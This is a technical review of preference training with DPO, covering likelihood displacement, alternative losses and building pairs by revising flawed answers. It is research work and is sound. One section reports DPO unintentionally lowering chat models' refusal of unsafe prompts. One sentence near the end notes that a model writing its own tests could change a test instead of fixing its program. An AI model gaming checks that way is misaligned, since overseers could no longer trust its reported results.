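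At first, it would take more than 60 such tokens to cancel the gain. Once the student gives 24 a probability of 0.90 and 27 a probability of 0.02, the gain falls to 0.12, and 13 later tokens are enough to make the whole chosen answer less likely. A worked solution can easily continue for more than 13 tokens.

The argument assumes that the correct number makes every later word at least as likely as the wrong number does, and that the two predictions share their logits completely. Real models only partly meet these assumptions. The number's effect on later words probably fades as the answer continues, so the losses should shrink with distance from the number.

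Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the probability of the chosen answer rose. That probability fell when both answers continued with "sentiment", and fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

They also give a general condition. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. After one small step on a single pair,

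$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big),$$

where $C$ is positive. The chosen answer loses probability when the overlap between the gradients, $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$, exceeds $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$. Shared text after the edit increases the overlap, but it isn't the only thing that can.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen answers' average log-probability falls along with the loss. The displacement is benign, in their terms, if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

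Some displacement is harmless. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one DPO step on a single pair also raised the probability of paraphrases of the chosen answer, and a student that switches to a good paraphrase answers just as well. Displacement is riskier in mathematics because few answers are correct, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. For a wrong-over-wrong pair, displacement might even help, since the probability the chosen answer loses could go to a correct one.

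The probability taken from a rejected answer could equally go to another wrong answer. According to *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), Ren and Sutherland showed that pushing rejected answers down concentrates probability on whichever token is already most likely. On a problem far beyond the student's ability, that token will often lead to a familiar mistake.

Displacement doesn't require long answers or shared text. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. The table shows how far the chosen token's probability fell during training, averaged over ten prompts.

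| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

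The first row is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. In the other rows, a model trained to prefer one of two answers with similar meanings became more likely to give an answer with the opposite meaning.

This happens because of how a model represents words. Before predicting each token, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, or vector, called a hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, and the token's logit is the inner product of that vector and the hidden state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Both words express refusal, so the subtraction removes much of what they have in common.

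Suppose each token is represented by two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for how ordinary the word is as a reply. Let "Yes" be $(1, 1)$, "No" be $(-1, 1)$ and "Never" be $(-1.5, -1)$. Then "No" minus "Never" is $(0.5, 2)$, which points mostly towards more ordinary replies and slightly towards agreement.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
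| No (chosen) | +1.5 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Never (rejected) | −2.75 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Yes | +2.5 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The student has learned the preference perfectly and is more than twice as likely to say yes.

This doesn't contradict the theorem by Yuan and colleagues that the chosen answer gains probability when the answers are single tokens, because the theorem assumes that hidden states stay fixed and only the last layer of the network learns. In normal training the hidden states move too, and that movement is what helps "Yes" in the example.

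### Similar wording and similar representations

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A higher score means the student represents the two answers more similarly. Computing the score requires only running the student over the data once, without any training.

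To test the score, they ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took sets of 512 from different points in the ranking and trained a model on each set. Training on low-scoring sets raised the probability of the chosen answers, but the higher a set's scores, the more probability those answers lost, without exception. Ranking the same data by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement.

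Similarity of wording and similarity of representation are separate measures, since two refusals can use entirely different words and still have much the same representation in the model. *DCRM* (2025) adds a third measure, the gap between the probabilities the reference model assigns to the two answers, which can also be small when the wording is very different.

The failure of edit distance doesn't refute Pal and colleagues' argument about small edits, because UltraFeedback's answers come from separate models and probably very few pairs differ by only a word or a digit. When a pair does, $H_w$ and $H_l$ are almost equal and the CHES score is close to 0, the highest it can be for two sums of the same size, so nearly identical answers are usually similar by both edit distance and CHES score.

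In a realistic safety experiment, displacement made two chat models much less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had the models write two answers to each prompt, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals over answers that complied. The training was meant only to increase refusals, but the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

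The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals on more than 70% of the prompts. A reward model selected the preferred refusal, and choosing at random gave similar results. So memorising an arbitrary label can change the student's behaviour a great deal, even though the label contains no useful information.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly raised the chosen answer's probability did too, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pairs with clearly different answers.

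That advice appears to rule out nearly identical pairs, while D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend making the difference between the two answers as small as possible. *DCRM* likewise favours pairs with many desirable differences and few others. The refusal experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because its pairs of two refusals had almost no quality gap. A corrected sum, by contrast, differs little from the original in wording but a lot in quality. Such a pair can still cause displacement, so a developer who uses one has good reason to watch the chosen answer's probability during training and consider a different loss.

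### Changing the loss

The remedies below differ in what they constrain. The implied rewards of the two answers are $r_w = \beta\,\Delta(y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\,\Delta(y_l)$, and both start at 0. Ordinary DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer is less likely than it was at the start:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda \max(0, -r_w)\big)$$

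The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. As long as the chosen answer's probability stays above its starting value, the loss is the same as DPO's. The penalty depends on the probability of the whole answer, so a gain on the edited token can offset losses on later ones.

A simpler option is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer:

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

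The added term rewards any increase in the chosen answer's probability, without limit. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that it can easily outweigh the DPO loss. With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, it pushes the chosen answer's probability up at least ten times as strongly as DPO does. Training then becomes mostly imitation, which is a poor choice when the chosen answer is worse than the student's own.

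D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that specify which way each answer should move. They test two forms:

$$\text{APO-zero: } -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l) \qquad\qquad \text{APO-down: } \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both, but lowers the rejected one more. APO-zero's effect on each answer weakens as the answer's probability moves away from its starting value, so once the rejected answer's probability has fallen a long way, the loss mostly stops lowering it.

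However, APO-zero doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer's probability will rise. On the first step, its gradient points in exactly the same direction as DPO's, so its protection builds up only after some displacement has happened. If shared text drags both answers down, the rejected one usually falls further, and the upward push on the chosen answer becomes stronger than the downward push on the rejected one.

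Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, limits how much the loss can gain from making the rejected answer less likely. It replaces the student's probability for that answer with a mixture of the student's and the reference model's:

$$-\log \sigma\left(r_w - \beta \log \frac{\lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the student's share of the mixture, between 0 and 1. The fraction can't fall below $1 - \lambda$, even if the student's probability for the rejected answer drops to zero. So if the loss is no higher than at the start, the chosen answer must keep at least $1 - \lambda$ of its original probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it can lose no more than half. The proof covers training on a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the guarantee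 doesn't hold for every pair.

The next table shows how much each loss has changed since the start of training for the three outcomes from the first worked example, which all had the same DPO loss. It uses $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 2.5$ for DPO-Positive and $\lambda = 0.5$ for Bounded-DPO. A negative number means that the loss is lower for that outcome than it was at the start of training.

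| Loss | Chosen +2, rejected −3 | Chosen −5, rejected −10 | Chosen +8, rejected +3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.219 | −0.219 | −0.219 |
| DPO-Positive | −0.219 | +0.444 | −0.219 |
| DPO with SFT term | −2.219 | +4.781 | −8.219 |
| APO-zero | −0.124 | −0.109 | −0.116 |
| APO-down | −0.073 | −0.245 | +0.068 |
| Bounded-DPO | −0.124 | +0.238 | −0.243 |

DPO-Positive, the SFT term and Bounded-DPO rule out the middle outcome. APO-zero favours the first outcome only slightly, and APO-down favours the middle one.

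With most of these losses, the shared opening also no longer cancels exactly. The SFT term and Bounded-DPO each give the student a net push towards text that appears in both answers. This is useful when a careful solver wrote the text, but less useful when the pair comes from a weak model.

Other methods change the weight of individual tokens. *Focused-DPO* (2025) divides programs into a shared opening, a changed middle and the rest, then gives the middle extra weight. *GAW-PO* (2026) calculates a weight for every token. In its examples, the weights are high near the point where the rejected answer goes wrong and low on drug names and formulas that the answer copied correctly. Both methods address the problem of later text more directly than a penalty on the whole answer does.

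### When each form of APO fits

The choice between APO-zero and APO-down depends on whether the chosen answers are better or worse than what the student would write. If they are better, APO-zero fits, because the student should produce them more often. This is usually the case when a stronger model revises the student's answer, or when the chosen answer is a verified solution to a problem the student often gets wrong. If the chosen answers are worse, APO-down fits, because raising their probability would do harm. By this reasoning, APO-down would suit pairs from two models that are both weaker than the student.

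D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on judged pairs from UltraFeedback, in which most chosen answers came from weaker models, and on judged pairs of its own answers. The table shows the average change on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, over 18 checkpoints. The two figures are for the June and August 2024 versions of the test.

| Loss | Other models' answers | The student's own answers |
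|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.7 / +2.9 | +0.6 / +2.7 |
| APO-zero | −2.0 / +1.3 | 0.0 / +2.2 |
| APO-down | +0.6 / +3.5 | +1.6 / +3.1 |

The first column matches the prediction, but the second is less clear. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero for the student's own answers because the chosen answers should be slightly better than average, and its best checkpoint beat APO-down's on both versions. But they used the test itself to pick the best of 18 checkpoints, and APO-down was ahead on average. The clearest support for APO-zero comes from pairs with revised answers, where it did best.

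D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tracked the probabilities of answers in held-out pairs during training. DPO behaved like APO-zero in the first steps and like APO-down for the rest, so a developer who uses plain DPO may get the opposite of the intended effect by training for longer. In real datasets, some chosen answers are better than the student's and others are worse. They suggest choosing the form for each pair, perhaps with a reward model's scores, but they didn't test this.

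### Later tests of the remedies

Cho and colleagues compared four of the losses on Qwen2.5 models. They first checked the training dynamics by repeating a small part of UltraFeedback 100 times. With DPO, both answers became less likely. With the other three losses, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. However, the SFT term pushed the chosen answer's probability towards 100% and moved the student far from the reference model. They then measured benchmark scores after ordinary training.

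| Loss | Precise instructions (IFEval), 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | Word problems (GSM8K), 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, but its leads over the next best method are small, and none is convincing by itself. Each figure comes from one training run, and the sampling error is about 2 points on IFEval and a little over 1 point on GSM8K. Cho and colleagues also found the best value of $\lambda$ on these same benchmarks. The results fit the theory about what each loss does to probabilities, but they are weaker evidence that one loss trains better models.

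Newer work confirms that displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 93,000 summarisation pairs. After one pass through the data, DPO had made a significant share of the chosen summaries much less probable. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, changes how the loss measures drift from the reference model. It reduced these drops in probability but didn't eliminate them.

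In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, the chosen answers' implied reward stayed between −0.07 and +0.05, while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2. An added SFT term should produce this pattern, but the paper has no run without the term, so it can't show that the term kept the chosen answers' reward near zero.

At least one family of released models uses DPO-Positive. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, describe a Polish language model trained on 72,000 preference pairs. They tried DPO, PPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO before settling on DPO-Positive, with $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2.5$. Unlike the version above, their formula doesn't multiply the penalty by $\beta$, which makes the penalty 20 times as strong at these settings. Developers therefore can't safely copy a value of $\lambda$ from one paper to another.

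The Bielik developers have kept the method since. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025) reports that DPO-Positive consistently beat DPO, ORPO and SimPO on Polish benchmarks, and *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) uses it alongside ordinary DPO. The team's experience with the alternatives is useful evidence, but none of the three reports gives scores for the comparison. Ociepa and colleagues also dropped every pair whose two answers scored within 2 points of each other on a 10-point scale. The remaining pairs had clear quality gaps, so they provide little evidence of how well the penalty works on pairs that differ by a single digit.

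## Revising a flawed answer to make the chosen one

The simplest way to get two similar answers is to edit one to make the other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues do this in CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). The student answers a prompt, and a stronger model improves the answer with as few changes as possible. The two versions form a revision pair, and the student then trains to prefer the improved one. CLAIR needs no judge to label the pairs because it assumes that every revision is an improvement.

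### What the reviser does

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to revise answers from the student model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They told it to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needed no correction. GPT-4-turbo first reasoned about what to improve, then wrote out the whole answer without mentioning that it was a revision.

They discarded revisions in the wrong format and those that changed the length too much, which usually meant that GPT-4-turbo had misunderstood the task. About 29,000 of the 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts gave a usable pair.

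One prompt in the paper includes a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. The student's answer gave the number in Paris as two, then as three a line later. GPT-4-turbo corrected the first number, which is the kind of edit the method needs. But it also added that three out of five is 60%, praised Paris as a culinary capital and removed a closing question to the user. A student that trains on this pair may learn to embellish as well as to count more carefully.

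D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared revision with three other ways of building pairs from the same prompts:

- GPT-4-turbo judges two of the student's own answers.
- GPT-4 has already judged other models' answers, which come with UltraFeedback.
- GPT-4-turbo writes a fresh answer, which becomes the chosen one, and the student's answer becomes the rejected one.

They measured the overlap within pairs in two ways. The Jaccard similarity of two answers is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$, where $A$ and $B$ are their sets of tokens. For "48 / 2 = 24" and "48 / 2 = 27", four of the six distinct tokens appear in both, so the similarity is 67%. The Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

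| Pairs | Jaccard similarity | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Revision over the student's answer | 43.1% | 1,108 |
| Student's own answers, judged | 39.1% | 1,258 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18.1% | 1,203 |
| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answer over the student's | 24.4% | 1,607 |

Revision pairs overlap the most on both measures, but two separate answers from the student overlap almost as much. In a typical revision pair, more than half of the distinct tokens appear in only one of the answers. These pairs differ far more than the ones that differ by a single digit, so GPT-4-turbo evidently rewrote much more than it had to.

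### Why irrelevant differences do harm

DPO trains the student on every difference between the two answers, relevant or not. If a prompt asks for a story with a particular last sentence, and the chosen answer retells *Little Red Riding Hood* while the rejected one retells *Hansel and Gretel*, most of the differences have nothing to do with the instruction.

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly with two simple tasks. In the first, the model had to write a certain number of copies of a letter, in either upper or lower case. The rejected answers had the wrong number of letters, in lower case. One set of chosen answers corrected only the number, while another also switched to capitals. Models trained on the second set quickly learned to write capitals but learned less about counting.

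In the second task, the rejected stories lacked a required first or last sentence. The student improved when the chosen answer was the same story with the sentence added, but became worse than before training when the chosen answer was a different story that included the sentence. This is good evidence for small edits, because the chosen answers followed the instruction in both cases and varied only in how else they differed from the rejected ones.

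*DCRM* looks for the same effect in ordinary chat data. It scores each pair by

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1},$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the chosen answer's lead according to a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits between the answers and $p_\Delta$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Halving the differences while keeping the same lead roughly doubles the score.

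Across many training sets, the average score correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, compared with 0.43 for the reward model's lead alone. These correlations could reflect other features of the datasets, such as which model wrote the answers. However, training on the highest-scoring pairs from an existing pool of answers also produced better models, which is harder to attribute to such features.

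### Results on the four datasets

The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also used to compare losses. The student initially scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the change in percentage points for plain DPO and for a second loss that reached a higher best score with the same pairs.

| Pairs | Loss | June, best of 18 checkpoints | June, mean | August, best of 18 | August, mean |
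|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | DPO | +0.55 | −1.68 | +5.05 | +2.77 |
| Revisions | APO-zero | +7.65 | +2.93 | +5.95 | +4.39 |
| Student's own, judged | DPO | +4.00 | +0.56 | +5.20 | +2.71 |
| Student's own, judged | APO-zero | +4.65 | +0.02 | +5.35 | +2.19 |
| Other models', judged | DPO | +1.10 | −0.74 | +4.30 | +2.85 |
| Other models', judged | APO-down | +2.70 | +0.64 | +4.80 | +3.52 |
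| Fresh stronger answers | DPO | −5.00 | −6.94 | −3.10 | −4.40 |
| Fresh stronger answers | SFT | +2.45 | +0.49 | +5.05 | +2.73 |

Revision with APO-zero gave the largest gain, 7.65 points, which closed 45% of the gap between the student and GPT-4-turbo. With plain DPO, revision gained at most 0.55 points on the June version, while judging the student's own answers gained 4.00. On the August version, revision and judging were about level under DPO, so a developer who switches from judging to revision but keeps DPO has little reason to expect an improvement.

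The choice of loss matters so much here because GPT-4-turbo's revisions are usually better than the student's own answers, which is the case APO-zero is meant for. APO-down lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points on the June version.

The most informative comparison is between revisions and fresh answers, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answer in both cases. SFT on the fresh answers gave higher average scores on both versions of the test than SFT on the revisions. But DPO on the fresh answers lost 5.00 points even at the best checkpoint, so a better chosen answer didn't help when it differed from the rejected one in many other ways.

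*DCRM* paired answers from Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct and always chose Gemma's, because Gemma is the stronger model. Training on these pairs lowered the AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 14.2% to 10.3%. When a reward model labelled the same answers individually instead, training raised the win rate to 20.0%. The chosen answers contained more emojis when they always came from Gemma, and so did the trained model's output.

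These results fit Curci and colleagues' explanation of why pairs from two fixed models can fail, but not the large gains that Geng and colleagues got from such pairs. Drawing the rejected answer from the student may make the problem worse, because training then penalises every habit that distinguishes the student from GPT-4-turbo.

### What the best of 18 checkpoints is worth

Each figure for the best checkpoint is the highest of 18 test scores, one taken after each pass through the data, so luck probably raised it somewhat. If 18 independent scores differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations above their mean.

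The scores from revision with APO-zero had a standard deviation of 1.98 points, so chance alone could put the best score up to about 3.6 points above the mean. It was 4.7 points above. Some of that gap is probably real, because models change during 18 passes. But a developer would have to find the best checkpoint using other questions, and would probably gain less than 7.65 points.

All the datasets benefited from the same selection, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the individual gains. With mean scores and the best paired loss for each dataset, revision leads the next-best dataset by 1.3 points on the June version, down from 3.0, and by 0.9 on the August version. Each result comes from one training run, and a single score on the June version's 988 questions has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Revision may well be better than judging, but these leads are too small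 to show that it is.

Another result in the paper suggests that the 7.65-point gain is fragile. APO-zero's loss has a separate term for each answer, so splitting every pair into two single examples should leave the total loss unchanged, apart from a constant. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split the revision pairs this way, the best gain on the June version fell to 1.40 points and the mean fell from +2.93 to −1.49. With judged pairs of the student's own answers, splitting hardly changed the best gain and raised the mean.

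Perhaps a revision and its original need to be in the same training step so that their effects on the shared text offset each other. Or results may vary a lot between runs. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

More than half of the 7.65 points came from 267 trivia questions, on which accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. Training on revisions of unrelated answers can't have taught the student many of those facts, so it may have learned to state more clearly the facts it had already learned. Accuracy on the 231 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. Results on mathematics were good but covered only 38 questions, so this experiment provides little evidence about reasoning.

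The ranking of the methods also depends on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended answers, judging the student's own answers and using APO-down gained the most, at 7.6 points, while revision with APO-zero gained 5.1.

### People as revisers

For Llama 3, Meta had human annotators compare answers from two models and then improve the better one, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to change (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). This gives a ranking of three answers, with the edited version first, the original preferred answer second and the rejected answer last.

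Meta kept only pairs with a clear preference and discarded those with similar answers, so its editing, unlike CLAIR's, was mainly a way to raise the quality of the chosen answer. Meta also added an SFT term to DPO, partly to stop the chosen answers from losing probability. The paper doesn't isolate the effect of the edits, so it shows that human revision is practical at scale but not how much it helps.

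Revision also solved a problem with filtering. When Meta kept only the coding answers that an earlier Llama 3 model gave full marks, benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed too many difficult prompts. Meta then revised answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. Filtering wrong-over-wrong pairs by score gap similarly removes hard questions, and revising some of their answers could restore those questions.

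### Models that revise their own answers

The best-known form of self-revision is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle and then rewrites it. The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Anthropic used the revisions for SFT. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* also uses revisions to build preference pairs, with the revised answer chosen and the original rejected.

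Cheng and colleagues apply self-revision to instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit and a required ending. Two copies of one model take different roles: the actor answers prompts and the refiner checks and corrects the answers. Each round of SPaR works as follows:

1. The actor answers each prompt several times.
2. The refiner judges each answer five times, and the majority verdict decides whether it follows the instructions.
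3. For each failed answer, the refiner writes several revisions and judges them. If none passes, it revises those revisions, and so on until one passes or the search reaches its limit.
4. The actor trains with DPO to prefer the successful revision to the original failure. The loss includes a small SFT term.
5. The refiner trains with SFT on its successful revisions and majority verdicts.

The search usually needed only about four revisions. Revision pairs scored 0.90 on a measure of string similarity and pairs of independent answers scored 0.85, so the difference in overlap was again modest.

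The table shows accuracy on IFEval and on FollowBench, which includes more subjective instructions. In self-rewarding, a competing method, the model judges its own independent answers.

| Model | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.9 | 63.5 |
| After SFT on a stronger model's answers | 78.0 | 66.8 |
| Self-rewarding | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| SPaR, after three rounds | 81.8 | 68.8 |
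| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 83.4 | 70.8 |
| SPaR, after three rounds | 86.1 | 74.3 |

The 8B model first needed training data from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the answers for SFT, about 9,000 judgements and 3,000 example revisions. Most of the gain on FollowBench came from that first stage. The 70B model had no such preparation, so its results are the best evidence that a model can improve by revising its own answers, although a stronger model helped write the prompts.

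The 70B model gained 2.7 points on IFEval, which is not much more than the sampling error of about 1.5 points on a single score, but its score rose in every round and it improved on FollowBench too. Leaving out the revision data lowered the 8B model's FollowBench score by 3.1 points. Neither model's mathematics or programming scores got worse.

### Hints and located errors

A stronger model can also help without writing the chosen answer. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, explains which requirements an answer missed and what needs to change. The student then writes the correction, which becomes the chosen answer only if it meets every requirement. Because the student writes it, the chosen answer should stay closer to the student's own style than one from GPT-4-turbo would.

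Wang and colleagues got 1,443 such pairs from their student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Training on these pairs alone had serious side effects, so they added reverse pairs. For example, if the prompt asked for two bullet points and the student wrote three, the teacher writes a new prompt for which three would be right. The original answer then becomes the chosen one, and the correction becomes the rejected one. The full method, BPS, added 282 reverse pairs.

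| Measure | Before | Revision pairs only | With reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 33.6 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.3 |
| Multi-IF (eight languages), first turn | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Multi-IF, second turn | 78.1 | 75.8 | 79.2 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.5 |
| Airline customer service (tau-bench) | 36.0 | 30.0 | 36.0 |
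| Average tokens per IFBench answer | 1,584 | 5,920 | 2,565 |

When trained on revision pairs alone, the student followed instructions slightly better at the start of a conversation but worse later on, and its IFBench answers became 3.7 times as long. It also became less likely to produce the chosen answers by the end of training, even though it had written them itself. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reasonable answers appearing repeatedly in training but only as rejected ones, so that the student learned to avoid them even where they would be appropriate.

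The reverse pairs largely fixed this, although not entirely for the reason intended. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the new prompts so that they no longer matched the answers, the third-turn score was 68.3, about halfway between the scores with no reverse pairs and with correctly matched ones. Some of the benefit therefore came from training the model in the opposite direction, even with mismatched prompts. The IFEval gain was also smaller across three further training runs, averaging 1.0 point rather than the 2.9 in the table.

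*BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) corrects single decisions by a student model that searches for information over many steps. Such a model can drift from the question. In one example, it should search for information about Einstein but instead searches for another physicist, Lenard, because his name appeared in a retrieved page. At each step, the teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a brief that records the original question, its constraints, the evidence so far and what is missing. The teacher then decides whether the student's next action is a mistake and, if so, writes a better one.

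In failed searches, the correction is the chosen action and the student's mistake is the rejected one. In successful searches, the student's first well-supported answer is chosen over an unnecessary further search. Both actions in a pair follow the same history, so they differ only in the decision at that step. The student, another Qwen3-4B-Instruct model, trained on 2,424 pairs. The next table shows its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions.

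| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9 |
| SFT on the teacher's complete searches | 24.8 |
| BOUND, with corrections written by the student | 21.7 |
| BOUND, with corrections written without seeing the student's mistake | 24.6 |
| BOUND | 29.6 |

The teacher's corrections worked best when they addressed the student's mistake, just as revision worked best in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiment. Chosen actions written from scratch still helped here, though. An action is a short query or answer with some reasoning, so it may leave less room for irrelevant differences than a full chat response.

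When the student wrote the corrections, nearly half the total gain remained. Those runs still used the teacher's judgements of which steps were wrong, so locating errors may be a valuable part of the teacher's work. BOUND also needs an answer key for its training questions to separate successful searches from failed ones, which limits its use where correct answers are scarce.

### How a revision can go wrong

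A reviser may miss the error. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) had several small models criticise and revise their own harmful answers. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to notice the harm, even though they did well on a separate test of safety knowledge. A revision based on a mistaken critique may improve only the wording, and training on it would teach the student to prefer better-worded answers that are still wrong.

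A model can correctly identify a flaw and still fail to fix it. In the same study, Llama-3.1 often identified an answer as harmful but added a warning and left the harmful content in place. The mathematical equivalent would be a solution that adds "let us check this step" and then repeats the error. Revisers can also introduce new errors. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues filtered revisions by format and length but didn't report how often the remaining revisions were more accurate than the originals.

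The third risk is that the model learns the style of the chosen answers instead of what makes them better. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, trained Llama-3-8B with SFT on its own revisions of harmful answers, then with DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, but the average score for ordinary conversation also fell, from 6.1 to 5.5 out of 10, and some answers ended by repeating polite closing sentences.

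Zhang traced the repetition to the SFT stage, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. Such a pattern could do even more damage in revision pairs, because it would appear in the chosen answers but not in the rejected ones. It is easy to remove these patterns before training and to check whether revisions are systematically longer than the originals. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest telling the reviser not to add length.

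### Without a stronger reviser

Self-revision is most promising where checking an answer is easier than writing one. A model that wrote three bullet points instead of two can count them and remove one. In Wang and colleagues' work, where the requirements were easy to verify, the student model could correct many of its own answers after a hint.

Code has similar advantages because a computer can run it. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on the model's own programming answers didn't help and could even make it worse. Meta then ran each program, showed the model any errors and asked it to try again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Meta used the results for SFT, but each failed program and its corrected version would also make a natural revision pair. However, the model also wrote the tests and could change a test instead of fixing the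 program, so the tests need to be checked too.

Without an outside check, the model has to decide for itself whether a revision has worked. Suppose each attempted revision is correct with probability $p$, and the model accepts correct revisions with probability $a$ and incorrect ones with probability $f$. The share of accepted revisions that are correct is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}.$$

If the judge accepts correct revisions at a rate of $a = 0.9$ and wrong ones at a rate of $f = 0.2$, 82% of the accepted revisions are correct when half of the attempts are correct, but only 19% are when one attempt in twenty is. So even if the judge is equally good on easy and hard problems, most of the revisions it accepts on the hard ones can be wrong. Searching for longer finds a revision the judge accepts for more prompts, but if the attempts are independent, it doesn't make the accepted revisions more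 likely to be correct.

SPaR shows signs of this problem. Before the first round, the 8B refiner judged that 71.0% of its revisions followed the instructions, and GPT-4o judged that 73.5% did. After three rounds, the figures were 90.5% and 79.0%. The refiner's estimate rose much more than GPT-4o's, probably because the search stops as soon as the refiner accepts a revision and so favours mistakes that the refiner fails to detect.

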